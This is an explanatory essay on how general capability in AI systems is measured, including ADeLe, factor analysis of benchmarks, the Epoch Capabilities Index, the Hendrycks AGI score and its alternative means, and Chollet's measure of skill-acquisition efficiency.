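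The detailed ratings look less impressive next to a single rating, for which GPT-4o was asked how difficult it thought each item was on a scale from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, this single rating improves on guessing by 0.20, compared with 0.25 for all 19 ratings together. Most of the detailed ratings' predictive power on new benchmarks therefore seems to come from overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop on unseen benchmarks partly to gaps in the battery, since 63 tasks can't cover every combination of demands, and expect better coverage to eliminate the drop. That is plausible, and they could test it by adding tasks with the missing combinations.

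These results also support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles. The random forest learns from a model's successes and failures without using the 18 abilities. The supplement's formula uses them, and its best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76 on the battery, with probabilities off by about 11 percentage points. The abilities came from the same battery, so this wasn't a test on unseen material.

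The method was weaker for reasoning models, which now matter most. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models between familiar tasks and unseen benchmarks, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the items, AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The problem for o1 may be a shortage of hard items. It got 84% of the battery right, and failures are hard to predict with few examples to learn from.

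### Who chooses the scales and levels

People chose the 18 dimensions and could have chosen the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues reply that they combined ideas from human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and that they count two dimensions as different if we can imagine many tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other. They don't require current systems to differ on a dimension, and they argue that this kept in the catalogue the reasoning scales, which might have told us little about the models that were dominant until 2024. In contrast, dimensions extracted from score correlations can change when the group of models changes.

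This is a good reason to choose dimensions in advance, but it doesn't show that these 18 are enough. The rubrics apply only to text and leave out navigation, images and robotics. The battery also excludes long answers and tasks with several valid answers, which are hard to grade automatically. A model with a high ability on every scale could therefore still be unable to operate a computer for an afternoon. The team presents the catalogue as extensible, and agents (systems that act through software tools) would need additional scales. The scales also need levels above 5, because the newest models in the study, from around the turn of 2025, had already outgrown parts of them.

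The AI Capability Indicators, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2025, cover a wider range of abilities. They describe five levels in each of nine areas, including language, vision, creativity and the manipulation of objects. Experts judge which level AI has reached in each area, so the indicators can include robots and draw on evidence other than benchmarks. But a whole-number level for an entire area can't predict whether a particular model will answer a particular question, and there is no reason to think that the steps between levels are equal. ADeLe also uses judgement, but it rates individual items, so other raters can repeat the ratings and researchers can compare them with the models' results.

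Neither system gives a single number for breadth. Suppose one model has abilities of 4, 4 and 4 on three scales, and another has 6, 6 and 1. If each task demands a level of 3 on just one scale, the first model should do well on all three scales and the second should fail a third of the tasks. If each task demands a 5 instead, the first will fail most tasks on every scale and the second will do well on two-thirds of them. Which model is broader depends on how demanding the tasks are and how often they require each ability.

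## Extracting one general score from many benchmark results

ADeLe tests one system at a time on dimensions that people chose beforehand. An older approach is to test many subjects and look for the dimensions in their scores. Charles Spearman did this in 1904 and proposed *g* (for general intelligence) to explain why people's scores on seemingly unrelated mental tests correlate positively. *g* is a *latent factor*, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly but infer because scores on different tests rise and fall together.

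### How factor analysis produces g

In Spearman's model, a person's score on a test is the person's *g* times the test's *loading*, plus a part that only this test measures. If we rescale scores and *g* to have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A researcher sees only the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. For the first test, the loading is the square root of 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, which is 0.9. With four or more tests, there are more correlations than loadings, so a single factor like *g* may not reproduce them all. Researchers then add factors until the fit is acceptable.

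Some studies of AI systems use a related method, *principal component analysis*. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across subjects, called the first component, and calculates the share of the total variance that this component explains. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, or one divided by the effective number of tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical share of 40–60% for people.

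*g* describes differences within a population, so it can explain a large share of the variance even if no system is broad. If three systems score 10, 20 and 30 on both translation and programming and zero on fifty other tasks, one factor explains all the variance, although none can do more than two tasks. If three other systems score 90, 95 and 100 on translation and 100, 95 and 90 on programming, the correlation is −1, so there is no general factor, yet all three are very good at both tasks. Subtracting 50 points from every system's score on a task wouldn't change any correlation, so *g* would stay the same if all systems became much worse at that task.

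### One factor or three

Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the results of 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tests, and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). The names are only approximate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the comprehension factor includes two tests that Burnell and colleagues had labelled as deductive reasoning.

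David Ilić reported a single general factor later in 2023. He and Gilles Gignac extended the work in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024. They analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. They prefer to call the general factor *achievement*, because the benchmarks seem to test what a model has learned more than its ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

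In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used newer benchmarks, including some for vision and computer use. The first component explained about half the variance and gave its main benchmarks similar positive weights. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at operating software but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude.

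These results conflict less than they seem to. For example, six tests could form three pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0.5 between tests from different pairs. The first component would explain 63% of the variance, so one researcher could report a strong general factor. Another could describe the same scores with three factors, one for each pair, that correlate at about 0.63. Both descriptions fit the scores, and researchers can choose between them partly for convenience.

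The samples also differ. Krakauer got a first component of 90% from 19 models on five benchmarks, so the five count as only about 1.1 unrelated tasks. All five covered knowledge, science, mathematics or short programming problems, which is a much narrower selection than Burnham's. The models also spanned a period of rapid progress, in which later models beat earlier ones at almost everything. This alone can create a general factor:

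| | Translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| First 2023 model | 20 | 30 |
| Second 2023 model | 30 | 20 |
| First 2025 model | 70 | 80 |
| Second 2025 model | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that is better at translation is worse at programming, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, it is +0.92. Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart also raises the correlations in its own benchmark data. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

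To see whether the general factor has changed, Krakauer divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks in each period. The first component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% from September 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised. They may be, but the last group has only four models, and he acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor with so few. With four models whose scores were completely unrelated across benchmarks, the first component would typically still explain roughly 60% of the variance, so the drop is very weak evidence for any particular structure.

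### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Calculating correlations between benchmarks requires models that took the same tests, but new models rarely take old tests. Exam boards have a similar problem when candidates answer different questions. They use *item response theory*, which estimates candidates' abilities and questions' difficulties together. It can therefore give comparable scores to people who took different versions of an exam, as Livingston explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*.

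Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to whole benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's general score, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α controls how quickly the predicted score rises with *C*. A model with *C* equal to *D* is predicted to score 50%. Ho and colleagues call *C* "capability", but it isn't the area under a characteristic curve. A computer fits all the values of *C*, *D* and α together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

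The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every *C* and every *D* leaves all predictions the same, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, has a *C* of 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. The table adds three later OpenAI models and an invented hard benchmark:

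| Model | *C* | Predicted on WinoGrande (*D* = 0, α = 1) | Predicted on a hard benchmark (*D* = 2.5, α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 5% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

On WinoGrande, o3 and GPT-5 score nearly the same, as do GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a hard benchmark. Because some models have been tested on both kinds of benchmark, the results can be combined into one scale that can cover a much longer period than either benchmark alone.

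Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, but the index belongs to Epoch. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In the paper, these models are 0.84 units apart, so one unit equals about 24 points. By that conversion, GPT-4 would get about 125, close to the 125.8 that Epoch has published.

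In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a general score of 167. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists it at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174. Small gaps mean little because the scores are uncertain. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. If the intervals for current models are similarly wide, the order of Astra and Fable 5.1 is uncertain.

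Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The formula makes this precise, since on any one benchmark the same gain in ECI always adds the same amount to the log odds. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the step size comes from modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. We could stretch the upper half of the scale and fit the same scores equally well with a more complicated formula. The logistic curve is a sensible default, but the benchmark results can't show that going from 150 to 160 improves ability as much as going from 130 to 140. The scale's zero is also a convention, as it is for degrees Celsius.

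### What the index predicts

A single number predicts most benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues measured the fit with *R²*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the benchmark's average. *R²* averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But they had fitted the formula to those same scores, so these figures show how well one number summarises known results, without testing it on new ones.

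A better test uses measurements from outside the index. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with such estimates to fit a line from *C* to the logarithm of the time horizon, and the rest to check it. The *R²* was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. This is useful evidence that *C* captures more than performance on the benchmarks used to calculate it. The evidence would be stronger if the models had been released at about the same time, because *C* and time horizon both rise steeply with release date and would be correlated for that reason alone.

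A model's general score doesn't always predict its results on particular benchmarks. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, meaning it does as well there as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Lee reports that it scores 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Astra still ranks first on the general index, but a programmer might reasonably choose Fable.

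These differences don't measure breadth. A model that scores exactly as predicted on every benchmark has the typical profile for the models in the data, and that profile could be narrow. A model that matched the others elsewhere but was far better at vision would be broader, yet it would fit the formula less well.

### A score that depends on other systems

Refitting can change a model's score even if nobody tests it again. Suppose models M and A both get 50% on a benchmark, and A's other results give it a *C* of 2. The benchmark's difficulty is then 2, and so is M's *C*, if M has no other results. Then model B, whose other results give it a *C* of 3, also gets 50% because it is weak at this kind of task. If we keep the slope and the *C* values of A and B fixed, the best estimate of the difficulty rises to 2.5, and M's *C* rises by the same amount, which is about 12 ECI points.

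Epoch AI acknowledges scores "may shift slightly" as it adds models and benchmarks. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, which makes a jump as large as M's unlikely. But the index is still population-relative and fails the third test for a measure. Epoch could fix this by freezing the benchmarks' difficulty ratings, as exam boards do with questions they reuse, but it would then need another way to add harder benchmarks.

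*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the ECI that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises how the new version handles perfect scores. No finite *C* produces 100% under the logistic formula, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. Replacing it with 99% gives log odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. This sensitivity may become a bigger problem as the leading models get perfect scores on more benchmarks. It is also a reason to be careful when comparing scores from before and after the switch to the Bayesian model.

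The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and say it is far from covering all economically useful work. Here too, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They suggest fitting the model to individual questions instead, which would solve this problem, but a collection with more mathematics than history questions would still favour models that are good at mathematics. Epoch AI adds that developers can train for popular benchmarks, and that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field.

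Skills that all models have, or that none have, hardly affect the ranking. If every model gets zero on a test of folding laundry, the test can't distinguish between them, so including it barely changes their scores. The formula assigns the test a very high difficulty, but we can't tell from the data how high it should be. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models have done well on them. An index of this kind can therefore rise for years while models remain unable to do an entire area of human work. ADeLe can at least record such a gap, because its rubrics set a task's difficulty even if no system has succeeded at it.

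### What could produce a common factor

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether *g* is a real ability or only a summary of correlated scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a general ability. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test used a random half of them, two tests would share about 25 of their 50 abilities, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though the overlap alone produced it. In other theories, abilities help each other develop, which would also create correlations without a single cause.

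Burnham distinguishes two possibilities for AI. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Both cases produce nearly the same benchmark scores, but only in the deep case would a model also improve at tasks that nobody has trained for.

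Ho and colleagues provide some evidence on this from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size and training compute but share the same data and algorithms. On average, ten times more compute raised *C* by about 0.4 units, or nine ECI points. This is evidence against the simplest contingent explanation, because it shows that developers can raise the general score without working on each skill separately. But the training data contain text on all these subjects, and a larger model may learn more from every part. A common cause such as scale can improve many separate skills without any of them helping the others. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns, but the number of parameters explained only about a quarter of the variance.

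The second component in Burnham's data fits the contingent case a little better. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models became very good at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to how much developers spend on training data for particular industries, since they would hardly need that data if every skill improved by itself. This spending isn't conclusive either, because training on one industry's tasks could also help with others.

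Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contain. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of a model identically, except that one gets extra programming tasks, and comparing their scores on law, translation and geometry. If the extra training also raised those scores, the skills would have something in common beyond being trained together.

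## Scoring AI systems on a list of human mental abilities

Psychologists have tested far more people than there are language models, so they can apply factor analysis to much larger samples. Their results also give AI researchers a list of abilities to test. The best-known list comes from *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* (CHC). The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have already acquired. John Horn added further abilities, such as processing sights and sounds. In 1993 John Carroll published a large survey of factor-analytic studies and arranged the abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. For example, repeating a string of digits tests memory span, a narrow ability that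 belongs to the broad ability of working memory.

Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this hierarchy. But the evidence for it consists of differences between people. If everyone recognised faces equally well, the theory would leave out face recognition, even if machines did it poorly.

### Ten domains of ten points

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC to put a number on progress towards AGI. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they divide this standard into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system's *AGI score* is the sum of its points, so 100% means AGI:

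| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition-level algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
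| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

At least 30 of the 100 points require images or sound, so a text-only system can't score more than 70%. This accounts for much of GPT-4's low score. GPT-5 improved most in on-the-spot reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model got any points for storing new memories, or any of the four points for avoiding invented facts when retrieving old ones.

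In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models. The scores are therefore about a year out of date as a guide to the best systems. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but its successors may not.

Systems earn most points by passing thresholds. For example, a top mark on two Advanced Placement exams earns a point in physics. American high school students take these exams for university credit, and about a fifth of those who take them get the top mark. Science is worth two points, which a system can earn by being proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. For pattern puzzles, Hendrycks and colleagues give a system one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile. They use a visual and a verbal version of each puzzle and score the two versions separately, so the puzzles are worth four points in total.

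Thresholds make the scoring easy to understand, but they discard information. The single point for planning requires at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, so a model that scores 89% on both gets zero, the same as one that can't plan at all. The maximum for mathematics is 10 points, which GPT-5 already had, so a later model that solved open research problems wouldn't score any higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately describe tasks rather than fix a set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and rephrase questions that a model may have memorised. This should keep developers from raising their scores by training on the test. However, it also allows two graders to give the same system different scores, as the paper acknowledges, and makes it harder to compare a score from 2025 with one from 2027.

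It's also unclear who would score 100%. By definition, nine in ten people fall short of the 90th percentile required on the pattern puzzles, and the mathematics tasks include multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. That is a much higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Giving all the tests to a few hundred graduates could show how much higher.

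### Why the domains count equally

Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability equal weight to stay neutral about which ones matter most for machines, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They don't give extra weight to on-the-spot reasoning, even though it strongly predicts how people do on other tests, because that correlation may not hold for AI systems.

Even with equal weights, an ability counts for more if it is split into more domains. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory. If we merge them into one and weight the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 65%, while GPT-4's rises only from 27% to 29%. CHC's reasons for distinguishing working memory from long-term memory in people don't justify giving memory 30% of an AI system's score.

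GPT-5 has at least as many points as GPT-4 in every domain and more in seven of them, so it scores higher under any weighting that gives those seven some weight. The size of its lead depends on the weights. For example, a weighting that counted only mathematics would give GPT-5 a score of 100%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights give too much credit to a system with a crippling weakness. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points for its speed, even though a system that can't retain anything new hardly seems generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

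### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding points lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. A system that scores 50% in all ten domains has the same arithmetic mean, 50%, as a system that scores 100% in five and 0% in the rest. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 50% for the first system and 0% for the second.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain. Instead of choosing one mean, Fourati uses a family of them. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

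*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. A system with 100% in one domain and 25% in another scores 62.5%, 50% and 40% under the three means, respectively.

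Fourati then averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

area score = ½ ∫ *M*(*p*) d*p*

The system with 100% and 25% gets an area score of about 50%. If we count a zero as exactly zero, the area score penalises a missing domain heavily, though less than the geometric mean does:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in all ten domains | 50% | 50% | 50% |
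| 100% in five domains, 0% in five | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 100% in nine domains, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 36% |

This gives area scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5 when applied to the published domain scores. Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report. Fourati also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although one of its scores is zero, which should make the geometric mean zero. That figure comes from replacing each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation stable. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean, so the 16% doesn't measure anything about GPT-5. The area score is much less sensitive to this replacement, and with true zeros it would be about 22% for GPT-5.

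The area score has a different problem, which is that it changes sharply when a zero becomes even a small positive score. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its AGI score would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its area score would have roughly doubled, to about 48%. Fourati sees this sensitivity as useful because it directs attention to the weakest domain. In a simulated successor to GPT-5, with 30% on memory storage and all other scores the same, the area score rises substantially. But many zeros in these data come from thresholds, so a model that narrowly fails a test can get the same zero as one without the ability. A small difference in ability near the threshold then produces a large difference in the area score.

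As further support, Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. Those results are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. This is very weak evidence, because GPT-5's puzzle score might have matched the arithmetic mean instead if the puzzles had been easier.

Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on how many abilities each task needs. Suppose a domain score is the chance of meeting a task's demand in that domain, and that these chances are independent. A system that is perfect in nine domains and scores zero in the tenth succeeds at 90% of tasks that need one randomly chosen domain, 70% of tasks that need three and 50% of tasks that need five. A system that scores 40% in every domain succeeds at 40%, 6% and 1% of the same tasks. The arithmetic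 mean equals the success rate if each task needs only one domain, and overstates it if tasks need several. The area score can rank two systems in the wrong order, as it does here by giving the second system 40% and the first 36%.

A zero in one domain shouldn't always decide the overall score. A professor who has been blind from birth could lose 16 points on the AGI score: ten for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for the visual pattern puzzles. Her zero for visual processing would make her geometric mean 0%. Fourati writes that an AI that completely fails at long-term memory or perception can't be considered general, but nobody would conclude that the professor's intelligence is narrow. Memory storage may well be more essential than vision, since it is hard to do a job without remembering yesterday's work. That is a reason to treat the two domains differently, but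 equal weights and all of Fourati's means treat them the same.

Fourati's method works for any set of scores, and the choice of mean can change how real models rank. In a second example, which uses 17 benchmarks from an evaluation report for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% to 57%) but a lower geometric mean (40% to 42%). The order changes mainly because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under every mean in Fourati's range, with an area score of 67%.

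### Profiles and human baselines

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework that avoids having to choose a rule for combining scores. It also has ten faculties, but it compares a system with a representative sample of people on each one and reports the results as a profile. A profile shows GPT-5's strength in mathematics and its lack of memory, which a total of 57% doesn't show. But two profiles often can't be ranked, so anyone who has to choose between the systems will still need to weight the faculties.

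Collecting human baselines fixes a weakness of the AGI score, whose human standard mixes exam marks, benchmark thresholds and percentiles. But the result depends on which people are sampled. If a system remembers eight words from a list, and adults remember seven on average with a standard deviation of one, the system is at the 84th percentile. If well-educated adults average 7.5 with the same standard deviation, it is at the 69th percentile among them. The Levels of AGI paper used skilled adults as its reference group, which would give another result.

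Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If almost everyone recognises between 98% and 100% of everyday objects, a system that recognises 97% will be near the bottom of the human range, although it fails only slightly more often than most people. In a domain where people vary widely, the same gap might hardly change the system's percentile. A profile should therefore include success rates as well as percentiles.

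### Human tests given to machines

Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether AI systems have the same narrow abilities as people, so the tests need to measure the same thing in both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that validating a test on people doesn't establish this. Standardised instructions let other researchers repeat a test, but they don't show that a machine's score means the same thing as a person's, a property psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Researchers would also have to check whether scores mean the same thing across different kinds of AI system, and whether the systems had comparable memory, tools and prompts.

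In one of the working-memory tasks, the test-taker watches a long film, such as *Wicked*, and answers questions about it, including who took credit for making a character levitate. Someone who doesn't know the story must follow the film and remember what happened, but a language model may have been trained on plot summaries and could answer correctly without processing any of the film. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for memorised answers, which an evaluator could do here by using an unreleased film.

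A score can also understate what a system can do. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but the example tasks include recalling a shopping list or the topic of an earlier conversation, and a model connected to a searchable record of its conversations could do both. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such additions as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness, and they argue that searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience. They may be right about tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. But people use notebooks too, and an employer who wants the shopping list remembered won't care where the system keeps it. An evaluator has to decide whether to score the model alone or the whole system, including its harness, and shouldn't compare one kind of score with the other.

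In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe a general mistake behind such inferences, the *ascription fallacy*, which is concluding that a machine works like a human mind because it produces the same outputs. They examine Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Because Centaur predicts people's choices well, some people see it as a possible model of human thought. Da Pelo and colleagues found that on a well-known decision task, other language models matched people's choices about as well when given only a description of the task. Since these models did not have Centaur's special training, matching people's choices is weak evidence that a model works the way people do.

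This objection matters less if we only want to know which tasks a system can do. A calculator doesn't add the way a person does, but its sums are still correct. The system's method matters when we use its result on one test to predict its result on another, because it may have learned a method that works only on the first. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat the pattern puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning, without assuming that they indicate a system's overall intelligence.

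### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which greatly exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI systems combine abilities and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do.

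Their argument against a single number starts from a definition of general intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But there is no correct way to divide up or weight these goals and environments. They imagine a Model X that divides up all cognitive tasks, weights them and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. A formula that penalises serious weaknesses doesn't help, since it is another arbitrary choice. GPT-5's AGI score and area score differ, which fits this argument well.

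They also think that using people as the standard is hard to justify. People can't sense electric fields in water, calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, or survive long in most of the universe, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't necessarily lack general intelligence either, just as people who see optical illusions don't. An excellent result on an IQ test also doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

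Hendrycks and colleagues don't answer these objections directly, but their paper contains a partial reply. They say they measure human-level AI and don't claim to cover every possible form of intelligence. They leave out physical skills, acknowledge that their examples are specific to English, and recommend publishing the profile because the total could mislead. This is a good defence of the score as a comparison with people, but it doesn't justify using it as a measure of breadth in general. A system that learned to translate another forty languages or to interpret sonar would be broader in the ordinary sense, but its AGI score might not change.

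Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably conclude too much from the lack of a uniquely correct scale. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weights. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4 is another example.

Comparing AI systems with people is still useful. If evaluators fix the tasks, the passing marks and the group of people, a system's score stays the same however other systems perform. Readers also have some idea of what an educated adult can do, which helps them interpret the score. But the score is relative to humans, and specifically to the people sampled.

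We don't yet know whether the AGI score predicts anything outside its own list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate. Only two models have been scored, which is too few to estimate how well the score predicts other results.

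## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A system can earn a point on a list of abilities because it learns quickly, or because its developers trained it on a million examples of the same task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a good measure should distinguish the two. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task as high as they like by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so its score doesn't show how well it copes with anything new.

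François Chollet, then at Google, doesn't object to scoring skill when we want a system to do only a single task. But if we want it to handle situations its developers didn't plan for, he thinks we should measure how efficiently it acquires skills. One of his examples is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that could have gone into many other skills. We can't conclude the same about a chess program, because its developers may have made it for chess alone.

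### The terms of the formula

Chollet's formula takes an average over all the tasks in a chosen scope:

*I* = average of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *G* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that a task requires, and *ω* is how much we value reaching it. *C* is a *curriculum*, the series of situations from which the system learns. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, each with its probability *p*(*C*). The other three terms measure information by program length, as Legg and Hutter's weights do, and Chollet divides each by the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

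- *Generalisation difficulty* (*G*) is the part of the solution that is still missing if we start from the best solution to the training situations.
- *Priors* (*P*) are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
- *Experience* (*E*) is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. The same information counts again if the system failed to absorb it the first time.

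Suppose the shortest solution to a task has 100 bits, and 60 of them don't follow from the training situations, so *G* is 0.6. System A starts with 20 bits and receives another 80. If we set *ω* and *θ* to 1 and use a single curriculum, A scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. System B also starts with 20 bits but needs so much repetition that it receives 280. It scores 0.6/(0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2, a third of A's score, even though both end up equally skilled.

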